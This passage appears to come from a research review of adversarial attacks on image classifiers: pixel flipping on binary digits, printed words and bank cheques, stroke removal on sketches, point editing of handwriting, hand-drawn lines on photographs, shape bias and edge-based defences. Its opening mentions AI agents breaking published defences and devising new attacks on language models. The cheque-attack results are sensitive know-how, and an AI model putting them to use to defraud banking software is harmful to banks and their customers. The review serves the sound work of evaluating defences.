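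An agent's failure to break a defence is weak evidence that the defence is robust. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that version did not have. The best agent broke 75% of the 24 defences that experts had rewritten as clean teaching exercises.

The scores rose quickly. In the July 2025 version of their paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that an agent based on Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and several agents together broke 37%. These figures are for models from the first half of 2025 and are a poor guide to what agents can do now. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised new algorithms for attacking language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The agents did much worse without a library of earlier attacks to build on. The code that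 Athalye, Tramèr and their colleagues released with their re-tests provides such a library for image defences.

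## Attacks on sketches and binary images

Some classifiers take images that are already sparse. Bank software reads cheques scanned in black and white, and a sketch classifier receives a few pen lines on a blank background. *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (Balkanski, Chase and colleagues, 2020) points out that an attacker cannot hide noise in such an image by changing each pixel's brightness slightly, because each pixel can only be black or white. The attacker has to flip whole pixels, or add, remove or move strokes. These changes reach the classifier directly because no edge detector processes the image first.

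### Measuring a change in black and white

If two binary images differ in $k$ pixels, the change has an L0 size of $k$, an L2 size of $\sqrt{k}$ and an L-infinity size of 1. An L-infinity budget below 1 therefore allows no change, and a budget of 1 lets the attacker replace the whole image. The only useful measure of the change is the number of flipped pixels.

That number can't be converted into an L-infinity budget for photographs. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 1.74, and flipping three values from black to white gives one of 1.73. Although the two are almost the same size by this measure, a defence that removes one may do nothing against the other.

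The number of changed pixels is also a poor guide to what people notice. Moving a vertical line 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide sideways by one pixel changes 40 pixels, but few readers would notice, while a single black dot in an empty margin changes only one pixel and stands out. Balkanski and colleagues therefore let their main attack flip only boundary pixels, which have at least one neighbour of the other colour. This restriction makes the attack flip more pixels, but the result is less noticeable.

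### Digits behind a threshold

Thresholding turns a grey image into a binary one before classification. It suits MNIST because most of the dataset's pixels are already nearly black or white. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) reports that about 82% are close to 0 and 8% are close to 1, so about nine in ten are far from a threshold of 0.5. The remaining 78 or so pixels in each image are grey and lie mostly along the borders of strokes.

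Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, trained a network on digits thresholded in this way and attacked it under all three norms. Some of their attacks replaced the threshold's gradient with that of the identity function, and others estimated the gradient from queries. After each attack, they moved every altered pixel back to its original value or to exactly 0.5, which made the perturbation smaller without changing the binary image.

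The table gives the accuracy that remained under all their attacks combined. Schott and colleagues designed the ABS (analysis by synthesis) classifier, which has a separate image generator for each digit. It searches for the drawing from each generator that best explains the picture, then chooses the digit with the best explanation.

| Network | Clean | L-infinity, 0.3 | L2, 1.5 | L0, 12 pixels |
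|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Ordinary, thresholded input | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Adversarially trained for L-infinity | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| ABS, thresholded input | 99.0% | 77% | 39% | 82% |

The threshold gave the ordinary network much better accuracy under the L-infinity attacks and slightly worse accuracy under the L2 attacks. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.3 can flip only pixels between 0.2 and 0.8, so it cannot change most of the digit. An L2 attacker can concentrate the whole budget on a few pixels. Raising a black pixel to the threshold takes a change of 0.5, so a budget of 1.5 can flip nine of them. Grey pixels need a smaller change, such as 0.1 for a pixel at 0.4.

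ABS shows the same pattern. With a threshold, its accuracy rises from 8% to 77% under L-infinity attacks and falls from 80% to 39% under L2 attacks. The thresholded version also rescales the class scores by up to 6%, so the threshold may not account for the whole difference.

Thresholded ABS still classified 82% of digits correctly when the attacker could change 12 pixels. Binary digits can therefore be hard to attack, but most of the resistance here comes from the classifier, because the ordinary network behind the same threshold classified only 38% correctly. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that their model might have an unfair advantage because its structure prevents the usual gradient calculation, and they designed an additional attack for it. The method doesn't yet extend to photographs. A preliminary version for CIFAR-10 classified only 54% of clean pictures correctly.

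Measured accuracy depended heavily on the choice of attack. Under L2, the thresholded ordinary network kept 84% accuracy against the Boundary Attack alone, but DeepFool, run with estimated gradients, reduced it to 5%.

### Flipping pixels in words and cheques

Balkanski and colleagues attacked systems that accept only binary images. Their simplest attack tries flipping each pixel, keeps the flip that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the right answer, and repeats. It needs the classifier's confidence scores but not its gradients. Choosing seven pixels this way from the 784 in an MNIST digit takes about 5,500 queries, whereas testing every possible set of seven would take about $3.5 \times 10^{16}$.

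Their main attack, SCAR, needs fewer queries. It first tries the neighbours of the last pixel it flipped and the pixels that had a large effect in the previous round, and otherwise considers only boundary pixels. It can flip up to a fifth of the average number of ink pixels per character, so if characters average 100 ink pixels, it can flip 20.

On MNIST, the simple attack fooled a network with 99.0% clean accuracy on 80% of the tested digits by flipping at most seven pixels. SCAR needed only slightly more flips. These results suggest that the 38% accuracy Schott and colleagues measured for their thresholded network, with up to 12 pixels changed, is too high. The networks are different, but that figure comes almost entirely from the Pointwise Attack, which starts from random noise and then undoes as many changes as it can. When Balkanski and colleagues ran this attack on their own network,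 it needed more flips than SCAR.

Printed text was even easier to attack. Balkanski and colleagues tested Tesseract, a widely used open-source program for reading text, on 100 images of four-letter English words. They counted an attack as successful only if Tesseract misread the word as another dictionary word. Flipping one pixel was enough for about half of the images.

Cheques were harder to attack. The software reads the amount twice, once in digits and once in words, and flags the cheque if the two disagree, so an attacker has to change both readings to the same wrong amount. Balkanski and colleagues licensed software that major US banks use for mobile deposits and succeeded on 19 of 111 cheques (17.1%), including one for \$401 that was read as \$701. In about three quarters of the successful attacks, the software had at least 50% confidence in both wrong readings.

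The high-confidence attacks flipped an average of about 12 pixels in the digits and 15 in the words, on scans 1,000 pixels wide. They needed about 1,600 queries for the digits and 8,800 for the words, and each query costs money on a commercial system. Balkanski and colleagues did not print the altered cheques, but they note that an attacker could give the banking app an image file instead of a photo from the phone's camera.

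Besides these attacks, they prove that robust classifiers of binary pictures exist. For pictures with $d$ pixels and $m$ classes, there is a simple linear classifier for which every class contains at least one picture that withstands

$$\frac{d}{4} - \frac{\sqrt{2d\log m}}{2}$$

flips. For ten classes and 784 pixels, that is 166 flips. But the theorem covers only the most robust picture in each class. A second theorem covers typical pictures, and shows that for some two-class classifier, a random picture withstands at least $\sqrt{d}/8$ flips on average, or 3.5 at this size. A random binary picture looks like static, so neither theorem shows that a classifier of real digits or words can be both accurate and robust. They do rule out an attack that is guaranteed to succeed with few flips against every classifier.

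### Removing strokes from a sketch

A digital sketch is a list of pen positions, with a mark wherever the pen leaves the paper. Bandyopadhyay, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *What Sketch Explainability Really Means for Downstream Tasks*, attacked sketch classifiers by deleting parts of that list. The first of their two attacks removes one short stroke:

$$S_{\mathrm{adv}} = \arg\max_{|S_j| \le \epsilon} L\big(f(R(S \setminus \{S_j\})),\, y\big)$$

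Here $S$ is the set of strokes, $R$ draws them as a picture, and $\epsilon$ is the maximum length of the removed stroke. The second attack removes up to $\epsilon$ individual points, which can shorten or break a line.

The attacker needs to know how each stroke or point affects the classifier's answer, but the ordinary method of drawing lines as pixels has no useful derivative. For attacks on points, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues use a smooth version instead. A pixel at distance $u$ from the nearest line gets the brightness $\sigma(2-5u)$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The brightness is about 0.88 on the line and 0.05 one pixel away, so moving a point changes the picture gradually.

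The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 network on Quick, Draw!, a huge set of doodles in 345 categories, and on TU-Berlin, which has 250 categories with 80 sketches each.

| What the attacker removes | Quick, Draw! | TU-Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 74.9% |
| One stroke, length up to 5 | 65.7% | 71.5% |
| One stroke, length up to 15 | 64.5% | 68.5% |
| Up to 5 points | 65.1% | 70.2% |
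| Up to 15 points | 63.7% | 68.1% |

The drops in accuracy are small, although Bandyopadhyay and colleagues present them as a vulnerability. The strongest attack lowered accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on Quick, Draw! and 6.8 on TU-Berlin, so the network still correctly classified more than nine in ten of the sketches it had classified correctly before the attack. The researchers removed lengths of no more than 15 because removing 20 or more would have visibly damaged the sketches.

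The small drops don't show that sketches are robust, because the attacker could only delete small amounts of ink. The first attack can't change a sketch at all if none of its strokes are short enough. SCAR can also add ink, and it checks the classifier's output after every flip.

An evaluator can test every possible single-stroke removal. A sketch with ten strokes allows at most ten such attacks, so trying them all measures robust accuracy exactly, without any worry about masked gradients. Trying every attack is impractical when points are removed instead, since there are more than two trillion ways to take 15 points from 50. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues score each point separately and remove those with the highest scores, so they may miss combinations that do more damage.

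### Attacking the path of the pen

Handwriting software on a tablet often classifies the pen positions directly, without drawing a picture. FGSM and PGD can attack such a classifier by shifting every position slightly. But *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* (Tamura, Iwana and Lee, 2026) points out that this makes the writing visibly shaky, because a pen line lacks the texture that hides small noise in a photograph.

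Their alternative changes which points describe the line. Each step deletes a point that strongly supports the correct answer and inserts a new one halfway between two neighbouring points that matter little. The insertion does not change the drawn line, and the deletion only cuts a corner. The number of points stays the same, but many of them change place in the sequence. For some characters, one deletion and one insertion were enough to change the classifier's answer.

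When the attacker had full access to the classifier, adding noise was more effective than editing the points. On handwritten digits, the Carlini-Wagner noise attack reduced accuracy from 98.9% to 0.69%, while editing reduced it to 25.5%. Editing was more effective when Tamura and colleagues tested the altered digits on a transformer, a different type of network. The transformer's accuracy was 97.1% on the Carlini-Wagner digits and 68.8% on the edited ones. For 3,755 Chinese characters, editing reduced the transformer's accuracy from 96.3% to 47.9%, while none of the seven noise attacks reduced it below 90%.

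Tamura and colleagues drew the original and altered characters as pictures and measured their structural similarity, where 1 means identical. On digits, point editing scored 0.75 and the Carlini-Wagner attack 0.76, while the other six noise attacks scored between 0.52 and 0.58. An inserted point would not affect a classifier that received the drawn picture, so part of this weakness comes from classifying the path instead of the drawing.

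### When only a few inputs can change

*Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a classifier is safe when the attacker controls very little of its input, using records of network traffic, not images. The attacker tries to make an intrusion look like harmless traffic, but has to obey the rules of internet protocols and can't control every measurement.

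Sheatsley and colleagues took 317 intrusions that the classifier recognised with high confidence and randomly chose which of the 41 features the attacker could change. The attack's success rate began to fall sharply only when the attacker was limited to about 12 features. With five, it was still slightly under 50%.

The result shows that restricting an attacker to a few inputs is not a sufficient defence, but the figure does not carry over to images. Five of 41 features is 12% of the input. The same share of an MNIST digit would be 96 pixels, nearly enough to redraw the digit. The classifier was also only about 77% accurate. Sheatsley and colleagues attribute part of its fragility to features whose values are strongly associated with one class, so changing a few of them is enough to fool it.

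### Lines drawn on photographs

Attackers can also add lines to pictures that are not sparse. In *Human-Producible Adversarial Examples*, Khachaturov, Gao and colleagues (2023) searched for straight black lines that a person could draw on a photograph with a marker pen. Their method repeatedly adds ten random lines, keeps those whose position most affects the loss, and adjusts their end points by following the gradient.

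The test used 500 ImageNet photographs and targeted the classification version of YOLOv8, a popular family of vision networks. One line changed the predicted class for 15.2% of the photographs, four lines for 54.8%, nine for 81.8% and twelve for 87.8%. These figures count any change of class, even between similar categories, such as from tree frog to chameleon.

Four volunteers then copied the lines onto printed photographs. Printing and scanning alone changed the network's classification of about a third of the unmarked pictures, so Khachaturov and colleagues excluded those. Among the remaining pictures for which the computer-drawn lines had worked, the hand-drawn copies changed the classification in 46.2% of cases. This rose to 77.8% when the search had allowed for shaky hands by randomly shifting the lines and erasing parts of them. In another test, volunteers stuck strips of black tape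 around a paper cup but not on it. The network classified the cup as a beer glass before the tape was added, and as a bucket or a paintbrush afterwards.

In *Adversarial Doodles*, Nara and Matsui (2023) used curves instead of straight lines. They chose Caltech-101, a set of photographs in 101 categories, partly because attacks succeed too easily when a dataset has many similar classes. The optimisation first finds curves that fool the network and then makes them smaller. Twenty people copied the successful doodles by hand. The table shows on how many of 400 pictures each kind of doodle fooled the network.

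| Network and number of curves | Drawn by computer | Copied by hand |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, one curve | 64 | 52 |
| ResNet-50, three curves | 247 | 208 |
| Vision transformer, one curve | 53 | 35 |
| Vision transformer, three curves | 171 | 131 |

Some doodles follow a pattern that people can reuse. Three small circles drawn on a helicopter made the ResNet-50 classify it as an aeroplane, and Nara and Matsui got the same result by drawing circles on other helicopter pictures. But at most 27% of the doodles that fooled one network also fooled the other.

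More recent attacks don't need access to the network's gradient. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) uses only the network's confidence scores to place coloured strokes 24 pixels long and one or two pixels wide. The attack tries 25 random strokes at a time and keeps the best, then replaces earlier strokes with better ones. On ImageNet, with a nominal 2% of the picture covered and up to 10,000 rounds of queries, it changed the classification of 98.4% of pictures on a ResNet-50 and 95.2% on a vision transformer.

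The 2% limit applies to the average over all the pictures under attack, not to each picture. Pictures that fool the classifier early receive few strokes and lower the average, so harder pictures can receive more. For example, if four fifths of the pictures stop at 0.5%, the others can reach 8% before the average reaches 2%, unless the attack's separate limit on the number of strokes stops them first.

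Gupta and colleagues also tried ellipses and circles of about the same area, and these worked well too, so small, strong marks of many shapes can fool these networks. Lines still matter for edge-based defences, because a black line on a light wall has such high contrast that an edge detector will pass it on as an edge. Khachaturov and colleagues, and Nara and Matsui, attacked networks that took full photographs, so their success rates do not show how often such a line would fool a network that receives only edges.

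### When the changed drawing deserves a new label

Robust accuracy assumes that the correct label stays the same throughout the budget. Write $h(x)$ for the label that people would give to a picture. The usual test counts an altered picture $x'$ as an error if

$$f(x') \neq h(x),$$

but the classifier is really wrong only if $f(x') \neq h(x')$. For a change of 8/255 per pixel, the two conditions nearly always agree. For strokes they may not. Removing the short tail of a Q leaves an O, and a classifier that then answers "O" is right, although the usual test records a successful attack.

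This is a minor concern for the cheques, because flipping a dozen pixels on a scan 1,000 pixels wide will rarely turn a written 4 into a 7, but it matters more for sketches. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues choose the stroke whose removal most increases the loss, and that may well be the stroke people need to recognise the drawing. Some of the 6.8-point drop on TU-Berlin may therefore come from reasonable answers to changed drawings. Nara and Matsui acknowledge that some of their doodles destroy the meaning of the picture, and Tamura and colleagues say that people still need to judge their altered handwriting. Researchers could check this directly by showing the altered drawings to people who have not seen the originals and counting only the cases where they still give the old label.

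A more robust classifier should fail mainly on pictures that people also find ambiguous. Schott and colleagues report this for ABS, whose adversarial digits often look like something between the original digit and the one ABS mistakes it for. The perturbations that fool the ordinary network with thresholded input are almost invisible.

A classifier can also make the opposite mistake and keep its answer when it should change. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) demonstrates this on MNIST digits passed through a threshold, which ignores nearly all changes of less than about 0.5 per pixel. Suppose someone adds two arcs with a brightness of 0.45 to a white 3 on a black background. A person sees an 8 with a fainter left side. The threshold deletes both arcs, so the network still classifies the image as a 3 with high confidence, and the usual test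 would count this as a success for the defence.

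## Shape preference in models and line-drawing recognition in people

Human judgement determines the correct label of an altered drawing, and human vision is also the main reason to expect outlines to be robust. People can recognise a cat from a few pen lines, and they still see a cat when a perturbation of eight brightness levels makes a network classify the image as a truck. These abilities suggest, but do not show, that a classifier relying on outlines would be equally hard to fool.

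### The argument from human vision

Irving Biederman and Ginny Ju (1988), in *Surface Versus Edge-Based Determinants of Visual Recognition*, showed people common objects for 50 to 100 milliseconds, either as colour photographs or as simplified line drawings. Overall, people named the drawings about as quickly and accurately as the photographs. Biederman and Ju concluded that fast recognition relies mainly on edges and less on colour and texture.

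Thirty years later, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, compared people with networks directly. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make images such as a cat with elephant skin. When answers matched either the shape or the texture, people's matched the shape 95.9% of the time and a ResNet-50's 22.1% of the time. People also did much better than networks on silhouettes and Canny edge maps, perhaps partly because the networks had never seen such pictures in training.

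Together these studies support a strong version of the argument. People and networks are about equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but they use different cues, and people are far harder to fool. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that people are robust because they rely on shape, which stays relatively stable under noise that easily distorts local texture. But their main experiments used noise, blur and contrast changes rather than changes optimised to fool the viewer.

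The drawing experiments show that people can recognize objects from edges alone, but not that they discard everything else when they look at a photograph. Aaron Hertzmann (2020), in *Why Do Line Drawings Work?*, proposes that the visual system interprets a line drawing as if it were an approximately realistic image. On this view, people can understand drawings because a visual system built for full scenes also copes well with unusual images. An edge-based classifier receives input similar to a line drawing, but it lacks the visual system that people use to interpret one.

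The argument also conflates three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that training a network to withstand attacks makes it prefer shape. The second is that making a network prefer shape helps it withstand attacks. The third is that forcing a network to use edges helps it withstand attacks. Edge-based defences depend on the third claim, but the best-known evidence is for the first.

### What a shape-bias score measures

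Shape bias is usually measured on the pictures that Geirhos and colleagues made. If a network gives the shape's label $n_s$ times and the texture's label $n_t$ times, its score is

$$\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}.$$

The score counts only answers that match the image's shape or its texture. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right scores the same as one that gets 80% and 20% right. A network's score can therefore rise because it has become worse at textures, even if it is no better at shapes.

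The standard test also uses only a short list of labels. When Kim and colleagues let ordinary convolutional networks choose from all their labels, the networks gave the shape's label for 4% of the pictures and the texture's for 21%. Many of the pictures are hard for people too. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, 88 participants scored 0.73 when naming the shapes and 0.29 when naming the textures.

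Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original conclusion. They object that the texture in these pictures includes colour and bits of contour, and fills the background as well as the object. The people in the original study also answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have biased them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead remove one cue at a time and measure how much accuracy remains. They break up shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid destroys the overall outline, and a 6-by-6 grid also destroys the shape of parts. They reduce texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and they remove colour by converting the picture to grey. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

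| Viewer | Overall shape broken | Local shape broken | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer trained on images with captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 loses the most accuracy when local shape is disrupted, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape. But the comparison is not quite even, because by their own measures the smoothing filter leaves about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle leaves less than a fifth of the shape. The network also loses a fifth of its accuracy when texture is smoothed, while people lose almost none. It may well rely mainly on local shape and still rely on texture more than people do.

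If Burgert and colleagues are right, the argument from human vision loses one of its premises, because a basic ResNet-50 already relies on contours and gradient attacks still fool it easily. They also found that networks for medical images depended more on colour and those for aerial photographs more on texture, both of which an edge map discards.

The preference also depends on how a convolutional network is trained. Geirhos and colleagues raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81% by training it on Stylized-ImageNet, in which every photograph takes on the style of a randomly chosen painting. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks learn to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture. Training with colour distortion, noise and blur reduces texture bias, while random crops increase it.

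### Robust training usually raises shape bias

The evidence for the first claim is fairly good. In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) trained networks with and without adversarial attacks, then tested them on photographs whose texture had been replaced by style transfer. On Caltech-256, a set of photographs in about 250 categories, the ordinary network correctly classified 16.83% of the altered pictures whose originals it had classified correctly. The adversarially trained networks scored between 19.75% and 22.53%. The gap was wider on Tiny ImageNet, where the ordinary network scored 7.25% and the adversarially trained ones scored between 15% and 21%.

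Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, so Zhang and Zhu also tested a deliberately undertrained ordinary network. It did no better on the altered pictures than the fully trained one, which rules out lower clean accuracy as the cause of the adversarially trained networks' better performance.

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) found in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* that, on the pictures with conflicting cues, adversarially trained networks followed the shape about 67% of the time and ordinary ones about 25%. In two of the three designs, adversarial training also made the filters much smoother, and in the one where they examined it, the first layer then blocked pixel-level noise. The individual units still responded mostly to simple patterns such as colours and textures, and did not become shape detectors.

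This suggests that shape preference is a by-product of adversarial training, which teaches a network to ignore fine detail that an attacker can alter. The network then relies on coarser information, which in a picture of a cat with elephant skin mostly indicates a cat.

A network can prefer shape without being good at recognising objects by it. In *The Shape of Events*, an adversarially trained ResNet-34 had the highest shape bias of any network tested, but it was no better than the ordinary one on silhouettes and worse on sketches, black-and-white pictures and Canny edge maps. Chen and colleagues' robust ResNet-50, however, recognised 22.30% of silhouettes, compared with 3.95% for the ordinary one. The two studies used different attacks in training, and Chen and colleagues tested only pictures whose originals both networks had classified correctly.

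### Raising shape bias does not make a network robust

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested the second claim on 48 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, so differences between the networks come from training, not architecture. They attacked the networks with PGD-40 at a budget of only 0.5/255, because ordinary networks have almost no accuracy left at larger budgets. The table shows five of the 48.

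| Training | Shape bias | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.21 | 76.2% | 18.4% |
| Modern recipe, no attacks | 0.17 | 80.3% | 39.9% |
| Stylised pictures only | 0.81 | 60.2% | 12.3% |
| Adversarial, 1/255 | 0.45 | 72.0% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 0.72 | 54.5% | 52.6% |

The network trained on stylised pictures has nearly four times the shape bias of the ordinary network and is easier to attack. Its lower clean accuracy does not explain this, because it also keeps a smaller share of that accuracy under attack, about 20% compared with 24% for the ordinary network. The network with the modern recipe has the lowest shape bias in the table and more than twice the ordinary network's accuracy under attack.

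Gavrikov and Keuper found that, among the adversarially trained networks, accuracy under attack was highest when shape bias was around 0.5. Among the other networks, they found no significant correlation between shape bias and adversarial robustness. Pooling all 48 networks could easily make the effect of adversarial training look like an effect of shape bias.

The attack's one weakness was its step size of 2/255, four times the budget, so every step pushed the pixels all the way to the limit in one direction or the other. An attack with finer steps might lower some of these figures, but it could not raise the stylised network's 12.3%.

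Zhang and Zhu's results show even more clearly that a network can become far less dependent on texture while gaining practically no robustness, although they do not make this point themselves. On Tiny ImageNet, a network trained with one-step FGSM attacks at their setting of 4 had 20.22% accuracy on stylised pictures, compared with 7.25% for the ordinary network, but only 0.13% under PGD. The network trained with PGD at the larger setting of 8 was slightly worse on stylised pictures, at 18.81%, but had 14.25% accuracy under PGD.

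Evidence is mixed on whether shape bias helps against image damage that is not optimised to fool a model. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on both stylised and ordinary pictures, which lowered its error score on 15 common corruptions from 76.7 to 69.3. But *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) found that higher shape bias usually comes with better robustness to style changes and worse robustness to noise. It advises against increasing shape bias as a way to improve robustness.

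*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) tested a related prediction, that models which rely more on shape can better use the edges that remain after an attack. Its attack destroys nearly all of a picture's texture but leaves some of the edges. The results went against the prediction for a vision transformer, which tends to rely more on shape than a convolutional network does. On pictures made by attacking one convolutional network, the transformer kept a smaller share of its clean accuracy than a second convolutional network did, with a gap of 8 to 11 points at all but the weakest settings.

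### Teaching a network to use edges

The third claim is closest to edge-based defences. A classifier that receives only edges keeps some real protection against adaptive attacks on pictures with clear outlines, and less on cluttered photographs. It is a separate question whether training a network to rely more on edges makes it more robust when it still receives the whole photograph.

*Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) found that training networks on edge maps raised their shape bias but did not consistently help against corruptions such as noise and blur. Training on stylised pictures did help, which the paper attributes to the variety of styles, not to shape.

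*The Shape of Events*, from September 2026, takes a less direct approach, using event-camera data. Instead of capturing ordinary frames, an event camera reports only changes in brightness at each pixel, so a moving contour produces a stream of signals while a plain wall produces none. The teacher model was a ResNet-34 trained on N-ImageNet, which other researchers had made by showing ImageNet pictures on a monitor and recording them with an event camera, so every photograph has a matching event recording.

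The student is also a ResNet-34, but it receives the photograph. Its training minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \alpha T^2 L_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second grows as the student's class probabilities move away from the teacher's for the matching recording. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $T = 3$, the first term has a weight of 0.8 and the second 1.8. The teacher classifies only 48.4% of its own test recordings correctly, which helps explain why the student's clean accuracy falls by about four points.

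The table compares the student with ResNet-34s trained in other ways. The PGD score is the area under the curve of accuracy against attack budget, from 0 (no attack) to 1/255, and higher is better.

| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on Canny edge maps | PGD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.212 | 10.8% | 6.2 |
| Labels and event teacher | 0.375 | 13.3% | 8.9 |
| Event teacher only | 0.487 | 11.5% | 9.1 |
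| Labels and Canny teacher | 0.270 | – | 7.5 |
| Photographs and stylised pictures | 0.428 | 25.8% | 6.5 |
| Added random noise | 0.258 | 10.3% | 11.5 |
| Adversarial | 0.572 | 4.4% | 24.1 |

The event teacher raises both shape bias and the PGD score, but random noise raises the PGD score more and hardly changes shape bias. The network that is best at recognising Canny edge maps is barely more robust than the ordinary one, and the most robust network by far is the worst at recognising them. Another control network learned from a teacher trained on the difference between two slightly shifted copies of the same picture. It scored 10.2 under PGD, higher than the event student, but was worse than the ordinary network at recognising sketches.

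The gain in adversarial robustness is also small and fragile. The tests used PGD-10 with one random start and did not include AutoAttack. The paper tests attacks only up to 1/255 because, it reports, all its models collapse beyond that. This is surprising for the adversarially trained network, which was trained on attacks at 8/255. If it is true of the event student, that model has no protection at the budgets used to test most defences.

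Even within that range, the student beat its ordinary counterpart in only 19 of 30 comparisons across five network designs. Most of the exceptions were in the two largest networks, and in the worst case the student trailed by 20.7 points. The gain disappeared when both ResNet-34s were trained with a stronger recipe. Under PGD, the student averaged 16.3% accuracy and the ordinary network averaged 16.7%. Under FGSM, the student averaged 28.7% and the ordinary network 34.7%.

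The other corruption tests show that the student relies on edges. It did better than the ordinary network under JPEG compression and fog, which leave most contours in place. It did worse under heavy pixelation, which breaks contours into steps, and under strong contrast changes and elastic distortion. Blur removed most of its advantage because blur weakens edges. Under random noise it was no better than the ordinary network and sometimes worse. A network that depends more on edges is more vulnerable when they are damaged, and an attacker can damage them deliberately.

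### Are adversarial perturbations high-frequency?

A common explanation for why shape should help relies on spatial frequency. Any picture is a sum of waves of brightness. Long, low-frequency waves carry the broad layout, and short, high-frequency waves carry fine detail. If attacks change only the fine detail, a classifier that ignores it should be safe.

This is partly true for ordinary networks. Gavrikov and Keuper write that attacks on ImageNet networks tend to use high frequencies, citing Dong Yin and colleagues (2019), *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. In Gavrikov and Keuper's own data, networks that classified images more accurately from low frequencies alone were also more robust to attack, and the most robust networks could classify almost nothing from high frequencies alone.

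But the frequencies an attack uses depend on the target. Yin and colleagues also found that attacks on adversarially trained networks shift towards lower frequencies. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Shishira Maiya and colleagues (2021) concluded that adversarial perturbations are not inherently high- or low-frequency, and that their frequencies depend on the dataset. An attacker who follows the gradient uses whatever frequencies the classifier responds to. Removing high frequencies stops perturbations computed on a network that used them. This is another way a transfer test can overstate a defence's robustness.

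Edges complicate the explanation further because they are partly high-frequency themselves. A sharp step from dark to light contains every frequency, with strength inversely proportional to frequency. The low frequencies show roughly where the boundary runs, and the high ones make it sharp. *The Shape of Events* splits a Canny edge map into frequency bands and finds most of its energy in the low and middle bands. An outline can therefore survive losing its finest detail, but not its middle frequencies.

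A short calculation shows which waves an edge detector lets through. Suppose the attacker adds vertical stripes whose brightness varies as a wave of height $\epsilon$ and advances by an angle $\omega$ per pixel. The horizontal Sobel filter compares pixels two columns apart, so the largest output it gives is

$$8\epsilon\,|\sin\omega|.$$

Stripes that alternate from one pixel to the next have $\omega = 180°$ and produce no output. The strongest response is to stripes that repeat every four pixels. If the detector first smooths the picture with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 divided by 16, this multiplies the output by $\cos^4(\omega/2)$, and the strongest response is then to stripes that repeat about every 7.5 pixels. A Canny detector therefore blocks the finest perturbations, but an attacker who knows this can use slightly coarser ones.

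Networks that learn from edges also differ in how well they withstand high-frequency noise. In the event-camera study, noise in a narrow band near the highest frequency reduced the ordinary network's accuracy by 29.6 points, the event student's by 12.2 and that of the Canny teacher's student by 35.5. Stylised training can also make a network more sensitive to blur than an ordinary one, as Geirhos and colleagues found. They suggest that their stylised network relies on sharp edges. In Gavrikov and Keuper's data, it kept 56% of its clean accuracy when given only low frequencies, compared with 63% for the ordinary network.

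### Edge filters as an attack

If networks are sensitive at edges, an attacker can use an edge detector to choose where to put a perturbation. Warnecke and Rieck started from this idea and trained a 3-by-3 filter that fools ImageNet networks. Earlier research had found that maps of the pixels that matter most to a network look much like edge maps, and that under certain conditions such maps equal the network's gradient. An edge map might therefore roughly substitute for the gradient that FGSM needs.

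Their simplest attack uses no information about the network. It runs a Sobel filter over the picture, multiplies the edge strength $E(x)$ by a constant $\mu$ and adds or subtracts the result:

$$x' = x \pm \mu E(x).$$

The success rate rose with $\mu$ on all three networks tested, and VGG-13 was the easiest to fool. Subtracting the edges worked slightly better than adding them. The trained filter was more effective because its output can be positive or negative. The edge strength used in the Sobel attack is never negative, so it can indicate where a network is sensitive but not whether a particular pixel should become brighter or darker.

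These perturbations are larger than those in most tests of edge-based defences. Warnecke and Rieck report a signal-to-noise measure that stays above 20 decibels, a level that corresponds to a typical change of about 25 brightness levels per pixel. By comparison, changing every pixel by 8 levels gives about 30 decibels. The networks also received full photographs, so the results do not measure how an edge-only classifier would perform. The attack is still evidence against the idea that adversarial attacks leave edges intact.

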